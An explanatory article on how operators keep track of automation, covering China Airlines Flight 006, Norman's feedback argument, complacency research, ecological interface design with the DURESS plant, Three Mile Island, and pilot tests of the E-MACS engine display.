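# Direct perception displays and keeping operators informed about automation without overloading them

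## Why do operators lose track of what their automation is doing?

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it, and steps in when needed. Airline pilots do it for most of a long flight, and operators of power stations, chemical plants and paper mills do it for most of a shift. They need to know the automation state, which is what an automated function is doing now, including whether it is on, which mode it is in, what its target is, and how close it is to its limits. A mode is one of several ways the function can behave, and the same input has a different result in each. Operators often don't know the automation state, and they learn of a problem only when the automation can no longer contain it.

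In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She gave two reasons to expect the checking to fail. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can keep watching a source for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by correcting for the early drift in the readings, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control.

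### China Airlines Flight 006

On February 19, 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was over the Pacific at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours out of Taipei, with the autopilot on. After light turbulence, the automatic system that managed its speed reduced power on all four engines and then increased it again. Three engines responded, but the outer engine on the right wing stayed at low power and went out about a minute and a half later.

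With the thrust unbalanced like this, a 747 swings and rolls to the right, and a pilot flying by hand corrects mainly with the rudder. The autopilot could not move the rudder. It could hold the wings level only with the control surfaces on the wings, by turning the pilots' control wheel to the left, up to about 23 degrees. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, used the flight data recorder to reconstruct what happened next in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

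| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:12:30 | about 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left, then back to center | 64° right |

While the wheel turned from 7 degrees to its limit, the bank hardly changed, and the heading drifted by only about 4 degrees in three minutes. The instruments that pilots use to judge attitude looked nearly normal because the autopilot was keeping the plane's attitude nearly normal. The NTSB concluded that, apart from the falling airspeed, the wheel was the only thing in the cockpit that showed the situation getting worse. It was outside the captain's regular scan of the instruments, and his hands were not on it.

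The captain disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster and regain speed. The aircraft rolled onto its back, dived into cloud, and fell to about 9,500 feet before he stabilized it. The forces in the dive broke off parts of both horizontal stabilizers. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured, and the crew landed in San Francisco.

Several terms from research on automation describe what happened in this cockpit. Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's limited mental capacity. The captain's was high because he had to restart an engine, arrange a descent and stop the loss of speed. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The captain had it for the engine and airspeed but not for the roll. Salience is how strongly a signal draws attention compared with its surroundings. The wheel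 had very little because it crept leftward slowly, over more than a minute. Overreliance is relying on automation more than its performance in the situation warrants. The NTSB listed the captain's overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, secondary to his preoccupation with the engine trouble and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. The board also considered fatigue, since it was past two in the morning in Taipei, but did not find that fatigue had impaired him.

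### Norman's case that the fault is missing feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used Flight 006 to argue that automation itself does little harm, and that the harm comes from automation that gives the people in charge too little feedback.

Norman starts from the control loop, in which something compares the actual state of a system with the desired state and corrects the difference. A pilot who flies by hand is part of the loop and feels each correction through the controls. Once an autopilot takes over, the pilot is "out of the loop" and has to learn about the corrections some other way. Usually there is no good way to do so because, according to Norman, the device works without one. The engineer's job looks finished when the autopilot holds the wings level, and feedback to the crew seems secondary because it adds nothing to that performance.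 The feedback matters only when the equipment fails or meets a situation that nobody designed it for.

Norman proposed two thought experiments to separate the effects of automation from those of feedback. In one, a captain hands control to the autopilot; in the other, to the first officer, who flies manually. For the captain, both are a kind of automation, since someone or something else is flying. If an engine then loses power, the autopilot compensates and the crew notices only by chance. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more," and the captain would start looking for the cause.

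According to the NTSB report, the captain of Flight 006 knew about the engine problem throughout, and more than three minutes passed between the loss of thrust and the loss of control. He did not know how much correction the autopilot was applying or that it could apply no more. Norman wrote instead that the crew was unaware of the developing problem and had too little time to find its cause. The NTSB's account is arguably a better example for Norman than his own version, because the captain lacked information about the state of the automation itself.

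But poor feedback cannot have been the whole cause. The same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two earlier flights that month, and those crews, with the same displays, restarted it and carried on. The captain's training manual also told him that when an engine fails with the autopilot engaged, he should trim the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centered, which would have drawn his attention to the wheel. And Flight 006 did have a first officer who spoke up, warning the captain about the airspeed and later about the bank. Unlike Norman's imagined colleague, though, he was not holding the wheel, so he noticed the bank only when he looked up after a radio call.

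Norman also cited a 1987 incident report in which a flight engineer on a three-engine jet mentioned that the fuel in one tank was dropping, though he was feeding all the engines from another and didn't know why. Because of this remark, the captain sent him to look out of a cabin window, checked the cockpit himself, and saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right. Fuel was pouring out of one wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for the imbalance, which had reached about 2,000 pounds. All three crew members could have seen the wheel turning, but none had. Norman took part in an informal rerun of the incident in a NASA simulator, and the flight engineer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the report. One informal trial proves little, but it suggests that knowing about a faint signal does not make it much easier to notice.

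Norman also described a failure without automation. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated on the approach, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer made his callouts and got no answer, but wasn't concerned because this captain rarely answered. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to realize what was wrong. Norman concluded from these cases that the problem is a lack of feedback, whether or not automation is involved. The cases also slightly weaken his comparison, because human colleagues don't always give feedback either.

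Norman could not offer a design. A programmer could easily write a warning for an autopilot that is correcting more than usual, or for fuel that leaves the wrong tank. But Norman acknowledged that the technology of 1989 did not allow for a system that could recognize an anomaly nobody had anticipated and raise it the way a colleague would. He was clearer about what to avoid. Alarms that each fire at a single fixed threshold multiply until they cause trouble of their own, and systems that comment on everything become irritating, like a "back-seat driver."

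### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Norman's argument concerns the equipment. Much of the later research took its vocabulary for what operators do with that equipment from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which divides the ways people deal with automation into four categories.

- Use is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by the operator. Trust, workload and risk all influence it, but they interact, and people differ so much that predicting use is difficult.
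- Misuse is overreliance. It leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions.
- Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that could help. Its common cause is alarms that go off falsely.
- Abuse is the work of designers and managers: they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and the operator's role becomes whatever is left over.

The false alarms behind disuse often occur because designers set an alarm's threshold by trading missed events against false alarms, but forget how rare the event is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of normal checks, and that a fault is present in one check out of 10,000. Then only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and an operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so the four categories are better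 used to ask where a failure began than to sort operators into types.

Flight 006 is a case of misuse. According to Parasuraman and Riley, how well people monitor automation depends on their workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and the salience of the indicators that show its state. All of these factors were unfavorable in that cockpit. The captain was busy, automatic systems had been flying the aircraft for almost the entire trip, and the sign that mattered was a slowly turning wheel.

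Poor salience doesn't fully explain the problem, though. The NTSB cited two earlier accidents in which DC-10s ran off the end of a runway after their crews let an automatic throttle fly the approach well above the speed they had selected. Airspeed is among the most prominent readings in a cockpit, but the crews still stayed with the automation.

### Two experiments on monitoring

These factors all occur together in an accident, so separating their effects takes experiments that vary one at a time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the engines for malfunctions. They also had to detect any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's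 reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes under automation, people were substantially worse at detecting automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability was constant.

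People who detect faults efficiently when they have nothing else to do can evidently read the display, so the misses came from where they were directing their attention. This effect is called complacency, which in this field means monitoring automation less than the situation calls for, usually while busy with other tasks. The word sounds like a reproach, and that may be unfair. Someone with three tasks has to leave something unwatched part of the time, and the task a machine is already handling is a reasonable choice. A missed fault shows that this way of dividing attention failed on that occasion, but it doesn't show that the person was careless.

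These half-hour sessions probably understate the problem on a flight deck. The participants met failures repeatedly, whereas a working operator may go months without one. The sessions also ended at about the point when, if Bainbridge was right, people can no longer keep their attention on a display that rarely changes.

The desktop simulation is a more serious worry, because professionals in a real cockpit might monitor better. A later review gives some reason to doubt that they do. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also linked it, as the 1993 experiments did, to manual tasks that compete with the automated one for attention.

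### Two remedies

If operators lose track of their automation because the signs of its state are faint and their attention is elsewhere, designers can try to make that state easier to see. A direct perception display shows the properties and relations that matter for a task as shapes, so that operators can see them instead of calculating them. On Flight 006, it might have been a bar that filled as the autopilot turned the wheel toward its 23-degree limit. Bainbridge's objection to any such display is that operators who think a failure very unlikely will not look at it. The bar would therefore also have to draw the attention of the captain, who was focused on his airspeed.

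Designers can also follow the rule that operators should be told what every automated subsystem is doing, which is close to the principles that Charles Billings drew up for aircraft automation at NASA. Nobody then has to guess in advance which subsystem will matter, and before 1985 few people would have guessed that the angle of a control wheel would. But keeping track of every subsystem takes attention, and participants in the 1993 experiments were already short of it with only three tasks.

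## What is a direct perception display and how does it work?

Direct perception displays grew out of James Gibson's theory of how people see. Gibson, an American psychologist who studied driving and flying, held that people perceive their surroundings directly rather than inferring them from raw sensations. The light that reaches a moving eye already has a structure that depends lawfully on things that matter for action. As a pilot descends, for example, the ground ahead seems to stream outward from the spot the aircraft is heading for, so the pilot can keep that spot on the runway without calculating an angle of descent. Gibson thought people also directly perceive "affordances", his word for the actions that surroundings make possible, such as sitting on a ledge of the right height.

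Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, pointed out that the properties that matter for running a power station are mostly invisible to the unaided eye. The process happens inside pipes and vessels, and even if these were transparent, operators could not see the balance between the energy entering and the energy leaving. Operators perceive the plant only through the control room, so a designer has to make those properties visible there.

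Designers traditionally gave each sensor its own indicator. Vicente and Rasmussen compared this practice to measuring with a ruler. Finding the area of a triangle with a ruler requires knowing the formula and doing the arithmetic. A polar planimeter measures the area of any flat shape directly, so its user needs no geometry. The psychologist Sverker Runeson had called the ruler a "rote" instrument and the planimeter a "smart" one, and he argued that human perception works like a smart instrument. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted control-room displays to be smart in the same sense.

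They illustrated the difference with the example of someone who has to tie a shoe without seeing it, by typing commands to two robot arms. Fifteen gauges show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. Tying a bow this way would be extremely hard, and the person would have trouble noticing a broken lace.

According to *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018), older interfaces typically held all the necessary data but did not make the important relationships stand out. Vicente and Rasmussen thought the data were complete only in normal operation, when operators can in principle work out the relationships with enough knowledge and effort. In a fault they generally can't, because the readings may leave out something the calculation needs.

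### Deciding what to show

Ecological interface design is a method for building direct displays from an analysis of the physical and functional constraints of the work. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) gave the full argument for it in *Ecological Interface Design*, beginning with a review by Rasmussen's laboratory at Risø in Denmark of 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 air accidents. The errors behind them arose when operators met unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. A common way to design a control room is to list the likely faults and provide the readings that diagnose each one, but this cannot work for a fault that nobody listed.

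The method therefore starts from constraints, which are relationships that hold as long as the system works as its builders intended. For instance, the amount of water in a tank changes only by what flows in and out, and an open valve with a running pump behind it passes water. A fault breaks at least one such relationship. An operator who can see the relationship break can tell that something is wrong, even if nobody anticipated the fault. To make the break visible, the display has to include every variable in the relationship. Since nobody knows in advance which relationship will break, the display has to cover every relationship that bears on the system's goals.

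To find them, the designer describes the same system at several levels, from its purpose down to its parts. Rasmussen called this description the abstraction hierarchy. The number of levels can vary, but five have proved useful for industrial processes. The examples in the table come from DURESS, a simulated plant that Vicente and Rasmussen used for research. In DURESS, two streams of water feed two heated reservoirs, and the operator works six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep the reservoirs at 40 °C and 20 °C while meeting an outside demand for water.

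| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Water at the right temperature, in the amount demanded |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Mass and energy entering, stored in and leaving each reservoir |
| Generalized function | The basic functions that produce those flows | Heating, cooling, and adding, storing and removing water |
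| Physical function | The components and their connections | Settings of the valves, pumps and heaters |
| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where the components are and what they look like |

Each level provides the means for the level above it. The heater supplies heat, which maintains the energy in the reservoir, and that energy keeps the water at its target temperature. Faults spread upward through the same links. A leak disturbs the store of water, then the balances of mass and energy, and eventually the water's temperature and supply. An operator can start at the top, where there is little to check, and go down only the branch where something is wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen compared this to repairing a television, where a technician who traces the fault to the power supply can ignore every component unconnected to it.

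Conventional displays tend to leave out the middle of the hierarchy. On China Airlines Flight 006, the crew could see the control wheel and the aircraft's attitude, but no display showed how the growing thrust imbalance compared with the correction the autopilot could still make.

### Skill, rules and knowledge

The hierarchy determines only what a display should contain. To decide what form it should take, Vicente and Rasmussen used Rasmussen's earlier division of behavior into three kinds, based on how a person uses information.

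- Skill-based behavior is smooth and practiced, like steering a car along a lane. The person responds continuously to signals in space and time.
- Rule-based behavior pairs a familiar cue with a known action, as when a driver sees brake lights ahead and slows down.
- Knowledge-based behavior is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works. It is slow, laborious and prone to error, but it lets people deal with situations they have never met.

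*The Ecological Approach to Interface Design in Intentional Domains* (Wong, 1997) illustrates all three with a woman walking along a street. She crosses a little gravel with practiced caution. If the gravel is too thick for high heels, she looks for a safer way around it and applies a simple rule, such as crossing only where she won't slip. If there is a hole in the path and there has been an accident, she has to reconsider where she is going and decide whether to stop and help.

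Skill and rules are fast and take little effort, so it makes sense to rely on them where they work. Vicente and Rasmussen cited an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers varied more than ten times as much. Judgments made by eye were rarely exact but always close. In a control room, an occasional extreme error may be worse than many small ones. However, judging sizes is very different from running a plant, and Vicente and Rasmussen themselves warned against concluding that perception is always better.

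People also rely on a display's appearance when the display does not justify it. In a study by Erik Hollnagel, another researcher at Risø, control engineers often treated an industrial process as if it had the same physical structure as the display, even though they had the training to know better. A display's appearance should therefore match the process, since operators may rely on it anyway.

Each of the method's three design principles supports one kind of behavior.

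1. For skill, operators should act directly on the display, for example by dragging a valve's pointer to a new setting instead of typing a command. Small visual elements should also combine into larger ones in the same way that small movements combine into practiced sequences.
2. For rules, each constraint should correspond to one visible cue, consistently. A cue that usually works but means something else in unusual conditions will lead operators to apply the right rule in the wrong situation.
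3. For knowledge, the display should show the abstraction hierarchy itself, which gives operators a model of the plant to reason with and saves them from holding it in memory.

A display designed this way should not force people to think harder than the task requires, but it should support hard thinking when they need it. If these aims conflict, Vicente and Rasmussen would give up some ease of perception to support problem solving, because the risk of disaster is highest when operators have to reason their way through a problem.

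### How emergent features replace calculation

The principles still don't tell a designer what to draw, as Wong noted. Much of the guidance on visual form comes from research on emergent features, which are visual properties, such as slope or symmetry, that arise only from the arrangement of several display elements. For example, the tops of four bars of equal height standing side by side form a straight edge, which visibly breaks when one bar drops. An emergent feature is useful only if it corresponds to something that matters, so the edge would be a distraction if the four values had no reason to be equal.

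On the Vicente and Rasmussen display for DURESS, one bar at the top shows the water entering a reservoir and another at the bottom shows the water leaving it. A line joins their ends. The law behind the drawing is that volume changes at a rate equal to the mass flowing in minus the mass flowing out, divided by the density of water:

dV/dt = (W_in − W_out) / ρ

The line's slant is proportional to the difference between inflow and outflow. If the two are equal, the line is vertical. If the bottom is wider than the top, like a funnel that lets out more than it takes in, the volume should fall.

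A second figure shows temperature, which depends on the energy in the reservoir divided by the amount of water. The volume of water sets the slope of a diagonal line. A horizontal line extends from the energy scale to the diagonal, then drops to the temperature scale. Adding water makes the diagonal steeper, so the same energy gives a lower temperature. If the temperature drifts unexpectedly, the operator checks whether the diagonal has moved. If it has, the cause is in the water balance; otherwise, it is in the energy balance.

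Operators can also learn from the figure to settle the volume before the temperature. Changing the volume shifts the diagonal, so an operator who sets the temperature first will have to set it again. When Neville Moray and colleagues studied a similar simulated plant, most people discovered this strategy after 12 trials. Vicente and Rasmussen expected operators to learn it sooner with the display.

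### An invented example: a tank with a leak

Suppose a tank takes in 12 liters of water a second and releases 10. The display shows the inflow as a bar 12 units long and, below it, the outflow as a bar 10 units long. Both bars start at the same left edge, and a line joins their right ends. The line slants by 2 units, showing that the tank is gaining 2 liters a second. A column beside the bars shows the measured water level, which should be rising at that rate.

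Instead it is falling by 1 liter a second. The difference between the expected change and the actual one is

(12 − 10) − (−1) = 3 liters a second,

and this is the amount of water that the display cannot account for. The operator does not need the figure to know that something is wrong. The line leans toward a gain while the column goes down, and those two things can't both be right in a sound tank with working meters.

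A display could instead show the same information as three separate numbers. The inflow is 12 liters per second, the outflow is 10, and the tank holds 600 liters. A minute later the flows are the same and the tank holds 540. To find the problem, the operator has to subtract the outflow from the inflow, multiply by 60 to get an expected gain of 120 liters, remember that the tank held 600 a minute ago, and compare the expected 720 with 540. The arithmetic is easy, but a busy operator has little reason to think of doing it, because each number may be normal on its own. For the same reason, an alarm with a fixed threshold on each reading might stay silent for a long time.

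The drawing could show small changes more clearly. In a tank of 10,000 liters, a fall of 1 liter a second moves the column by a hundredth of one percent each second, too little to see at a glance. A designer could convert the measured change into a second leaning line, so that the two lines coincide unless water is going missing. Some engine displays go further, using deviation bars that show only the gap between a measured value and the value a model predicts.

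Even a perfect drawing wouldn't show why three liters are missing. The cause may be a leak, a faulty meter or an outlet that the designer forgot.

### What the method needs

The designer can only display constraints that someone has worked out, which Vicente and Rasmussen listed first among the method's limitations. Water tanks and power stations obey laws of nature that engineers can write as equations. Wong contrasted them with work such as dispatching ambulances, where what happens next depends on people's intentions, decisions and social rules. An analyst can describe those too, but can't use them to predict the next minute the way an engineer can use an equation to predict the level of a tank. Automation also has modes and targets, which a display of the plant alone does not show.

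The plant also needs adequate sensors. Every reading is noisy and no model of a plant is exact, so the expected and measured values will differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. If the meters in the invented tank vary by half a liter a second, a leak of 3 liters a second would still show, but a leak of a quarter of a liter a second probably would not. Vicente and Rasmussen left open how well operators would perform with such a display when its data are uncertain. Some variables, particularly at the higher levels of the hierarchy, may have no sensor.

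Operators also have to learn to read the display, because a leaning line means nothing to someone who does not know what it stands for. Ecological interface design is for experienced, rigorously trained operators who use the same interface every day. It still requires instruction, because everyday practice rarely includes the important faults.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that an indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The light was there because the valve had stuck open once before, about a year earlier.

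The staff also had no instrument that showed whether water covered the reactor core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. They assumed the core was covered as long as the water level was high enough in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the system. When the pressurizer was close to filling completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated and partly melted.

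The DURESS display draws each valve's setting and, separately, the flow through it, so a blocked valve appears as an open setting with no flow. At Three Mile Island, the valve light showed only the command sent to the valve, but the operators took it for the valve's actual state. Drawing the same signals as shapes would not have helped. A direct display based on the valve light's signal and the pressurizer level would probably have shown a closed valve and plenty of water, and it might have been more convincing than the original panel.

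Vicente and Rasmussen argued that the display should have shown something more fundamental, that the pressure had fallen to the point at which the cooling water boils, which engineers call saturation. Once this happens, steam forms elsewhere in the system and the pressurizer level no longer reliably indicates the amount of water. With such a display, operators could have seen saturation without relying on the valve light. But the President's Commission also found that they had never been specifically trained in the dangers of saturation and did not recognize its significance when it occurred. Without that training, they might not have understood a display of saturation either.

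### When a false picture looks coherent

A faulty sensor can also hide a fault. The table uses the same invented tank, which takes in 12 liters a second, releases 10 through its outlet and leaks 3.

| Source of the data | Inflow drawn | Outflow drawn | Change shown by the line | Measured change in level | Mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both flow meters work | 12 | 10 | +2 | −1 | 3 |
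| The inflow meter reads 3 too low | 9 | 10 | −1 | −1 | none |
| Software calculates the outflow from the inflow and the level | 12 | 13 | −1 | −1 | none |

With the faulty inflow meter, the line leans toward a loss and the level falls to match. The tank appears to be draining because too little water is coming in, so the operator opens the inlet valve further. An exact match would be a coincidence, since the leak and the meter error would have to be the same size. But a meter that reads 2 liters too low would still shrink the visible mismatch from 3 liters to 1, which an operator could easily mistake for noise.

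Calculating the outflow is more troubling because it can hide a leak without a second fault. Suppose the tank has no outflow meter, and the designer calculates outflow by assuming that any water that came in and is no longer in the tank left through the outlet. The mass balance then always holds, and any leak appears as ordinary outflow. Vicente and Rasmussen suggested that analysis can sometimes supply a variable that no sensor measures. This is reasonable if the calculation does not use the relationship that the display is supposed to test.

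Operators may not be suspicious enough to catch such errors. Vicente and Rasmussen described experiments in which people estimated the chances of failures from a diagram that left some of them out. Both novices and technical experts neglected the missing ones. In a study of management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram. These studies used paper diagrams, not live displays with broken sensors, but they suggest that a tidy diagram discourages people from asking what it omits.

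### Is it really direct?

Gibson's theory was controversial before anyone applied it to control rooms. In 1981, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn criticized his claim that people can perceive the world without any inference, and Gibson's followers published a long reply the same year. Vicente and Rasmussen raised a further objection to their own use of the theory for displays, asking how perception can be direct if a computer stands between the operator and the plant.

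They replied that directness is a matter of degree, and that Gibson had thought so too. A person who looks at a distant object through a telescope has less information than someone standing beside it, and may have to infer the rest. A computer display is less direct still, because the screen is an object with properties of its own, whereas light is completely transparent. The designer aims to make the computer as transparent as possible and leave as little as possible to inference. They compared the result to infrared goggles, which show the shapes of things in the dark but not their colors.

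This reply rightly gives up the strict sense of "direct," since someone has to choose the variables and write the equations, and the operator has to learn what the shapes mean. That doesn't undermine the practical claim, which is only that operators can judge the state of the plant faster or more accurately from the shapes than from separate numbers. Experiments can test that claim without settling how vision works.

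But the concession matters for safety. A person who doubts what they see directly can move closer or look from another side. Gibson observed that instruments prevent this checking because someone else has already extracted the information. Vicente and Rasmussen wrote of control rooms, "You have to trust the designer." The operator sees only the properties that the designer chose, and a fault can make some other property important. In the shoe-tying example, lace tension would help diagnose a broken lace, but none of the fifteen meters measures it.

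Vicente and Rasmussen thought that the abstraction hierarchy limits this danger. Mass and energy are conserved in every fault, foreseen or not, so a display that includes mass and energy balances always gives operators something to reason from. The argument is convincing for faults in the plant if the measurements are sound. For faults in the measurements, operators need a second, independent source, such as a flow reading beside a valve's indicator light.

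## Do these displays help people detect and identify faults?

A person supervising a machine has to detect a fault, identify it, and act on it. A display can help with one of these steps and not the others, so it matters which step an experiment measured. Some of the most detailed experiments used a jet engine display from NASA's Langley Research Center called the Engine Monitoring and Control System (E-MACS). Abbott (1990), in *A Simulation Evaluation of the Engine Monitoring and Control System Display*, described the design and tested it with pilots.

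### How E-MACS works

In a conventional cockpit, pilots set engine power by watching one gauge, which shows either a pressure ratio or compressor speed. They check the engine's health by comparing the pointer on each gauge, usually five or more per engine, with the marked limits. A fault may go unnoticed until it pushes a reading past a limit.

E-MACS separates setting power from checking engine health. For setting power, a column shows thrust as a percentage of the most the engine can produce in the current conditions without exceeding any of its limits. This maximum is always at the same height on the scale, whatever the temperature or airport elevation, and pilots don't have to look up the takeoff setting in a chart.

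E-MACS shows engine health with deviation bars, which compare each reading with what a mathematical model predicts for a healthy engine in the current conditions. A bar is green up to a difference of 10%, amber from 10% to 15%, and red beyond that. When the engine is healthy, all the bars are close to zero and form a nearly flat row, so a fault appears as a break in the row. Abbott cited earlier experiments in which adding more bars to this kind of display did not increase the time people took to notice an abnormal state.

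One of the faults that pilots later met in a simulator works as an example. During takeoff, the speed of the low-pressure compressor, which pilots call N1, should rise to 110% of its reference value. On one engine it stops at 93%. The bar for N1 then shows

(93 − 110) / 110 = −0.155,

or 15.5% below the prediction. It extends downward and is red, though only just, since red begins at 93.5% and amber at 99%. A reading of 93% is not abnormal in itself. If the pilot pulls the throttle back until the model also predicts 93%, the same reading produces a bar of zero height. A fixed mark on a gauge can't make that distinction.

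Fixed limits still matter, because an engine can run exactly as predicted and be close to its maximum. Abbott therefore combined these limits with the model's predictions. In that study, the engine's caution range for N1 began at 94%. Once N1 reached 89%, the bar reflected this limit as well as the model, and it entered the amber range at 94% even if the engine was healthy.

### Detecting faults in a glance

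Abbott compared E-MACS with an electronic display modeled on the one in the Boeing 757 and 767. Ten of the 16 pilots were from the US Air Force, five were NASA test pilots and one was from an airline. They saw the engine displays for only two to four seconds at a time, at set moments during a takeoff or in flight. Abbott chose these durations after recording how long three other pilots looked at their engine displays. Each of the 16 pilots encountered two failures on each display, for a total of 32 per display.

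With E-MACS the pilots detected all 32 failures. With the traditional display they detected 18, a rate Abbott gave as 57%. In ten of the 14 failures they missed, the engine was working badly but its readings were still within their limits.

A single type of fault accounts for eight of the misses. Abbott modeled it on the crash of an Air Florida Boeing 737, which hit a bridge near Washington National Airport in January 1982. A blocked probe makes the pressure ratio on both engines read too high, so a pilot who sets power by that gauge gets less thrust than it shows. No pilot detected this fault with the traditional display. Comparing the engines would not have helped, since both gauges were wrong. E-MACS also showed a thrust estimate that came from the model rather than the engine, which gave pilots the independent source they need when a sensor is faulty. Excluding this fault from the count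 raises the traditional display's detection rate to 18 out of 24, or 75%.

The test also left out the alerting system that a real aircraft has. Four of the missed failures involved readings outside their limits, so an alarm would probably have alerted the pilots to them. The pilots had no flying to do, so the test could not show whether they would look at the bars when busy.

### Detecting faults while flying

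Summers (1993), in *Evaluation of Advanced Displays for Engine Monitoring and Control*, addressed both of these weaknesses in a study by the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. Twelve pilots flew a simulated MD-11, an airliner with three engines, by hand. Nine of them were airline pilots, two worked for the Federal Aviation Administration, and one was a company test pilot. An experimenter in the copilot's seat followed their instructions but never mentioned an engine problem. The pilots used three displays:

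- The conventional display showed each reading as a vertical tape with fixed limits, as in the MD-11.
- E-MACS showed the deviation bars.
- Display by exception normally showed only thrust. If a reading differed from the model's prediction by more than 10%, all the readings for that engine appeared, with a green mark at each predicted value, and the abnormal tape turned amber.

All three displays had the same alerts, a caution light and a written message with no sound, but only some faults triggered them. Each pilot faced eight faults on each display, for a total of 96 trials per display across the group.

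| Fault | Alert | Pilots who missed it on the conventional display | Displays on which pilots detected it faster than on the conventional one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engine overheats while starting ("hot start") | no | 0 of 12 | neither |
| Engine fails to reach full speed while starting ("hung start") | no | 2 of 12 | both |
| Low N1 at takeoff | no | 3 of 12 | both |
| High exhaust temperature at takeoff | yes | 0 of 12 | both |
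| Low oil pressure in the climb | yes | 0 of 12 | display by exception |
| Compressor stall in the climb | yes | 0 of 12 | neither |
| Falling oil quantity on the way to cruise | no | 5 of 12 | both |
| High oil temperature on the way to cruise | yes | 0 of 12 | both |

The pilots missed 10 of the 96 faults with the conventional display and none with the other two, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. With the conventional display, they missed about a fifth of the faults that had no alert and none of those that had one. Half of the misses were harmless because they involved a falling oil quantity, which required no action during the flight. Summers did not count missing it as an error.

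The three pilots who missed the low N1 had seen its effect, a swing to one side as the aircraft began to roll. One abandoned two takeoffs before realizing that an engine was at fault. Another thought he had caused the swing himself, and the third blamed the simulator. Summers also described an engine-failure light that was supposed to come on at takeoff when two engines differed in N1 by 10%. It is hard to see how three pilots missed a difference of 17 points if the light was working.

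Earlier detection probably mattered most when the exhaust temperature rose during takeoff. The rise began at about 40 knots, but the alert came only when the temperature reached its amber limit. With the conventional display, four pilots abandoned the takeoff at around 130 knots. The others did not notice the fault before lifting the nose, or waited until they were in the air to deal with it. With E-MACS and display by exception, pilots stopped well below the highest speed at which a crew may abandon a takeoff. A deviation bar can therefore be useful even when an alert would also lead to detection, because the bar shows the problem while there is more time to act.

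### Identifying the fault

The new displays did not help pilots work out what was wrong, and E-MACS may have made it harder. Summers counted 5 recognition errors with the conventional display, 10 with E-MACS and 6 with display by exception. The difference was not statistically significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

These totals mix two kinds of error. The five with the conventional display were hung starts and low N1 faults that pilots had not detected. Pilots detected 86 faults on that display and made no recorded errors in identifying them. With E-MACS they detected all 96 faults and made errors in identifying ten. Summers did not test the difference in this form, and it may be partly an artifact, because the faults that pilots missed on the conventional display could also have been the hardest to identify. But these results are not evidence that a pilot who has noticed a fault will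 understand it better from deviation bars.

Summers attributed eight of the ten E-MACS errors to a misidentified engine, although the causes listed in the text add up to eleven. In three cases the pilot shut down the wrong engine, and this also happened once with display by exception. Shutting down the wrong engine in a three-engine aircraft leaves only one healthy engine running.

The layout is a likely cause. Abbott had placed the left and right engines' bars for each reading side by side, so that pilots could compare, for example, the two exhaust temperatures. Summers grouped all the bars by engine, expecting this to be more meaningful. Eight of the 12 pilots said the grouping was confusing, and Summers recommended going back to grouping by reading, which is how pilots learn to scan conventional instruments. That seems sensible, but neither study shows that grouping by reading would have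 prevented the errors, because Summers tested only the new grouping and Abbott reported whether pilots detected a failure, not whether they identified it correctly.

Color also misled some pilots. In a hung start, the engine is too slow and cool, so its bars drop below the prediction and turn red. Two pilots mistook this for a hot start, and three complained about red bars for low readings. On the conventional display, red meant that a reading had passed a limit, but on E-MACS it could also mean that a reading was far below the model's prediction. Vicente and Rasmussen had warned against this kind of inconsistent cue.

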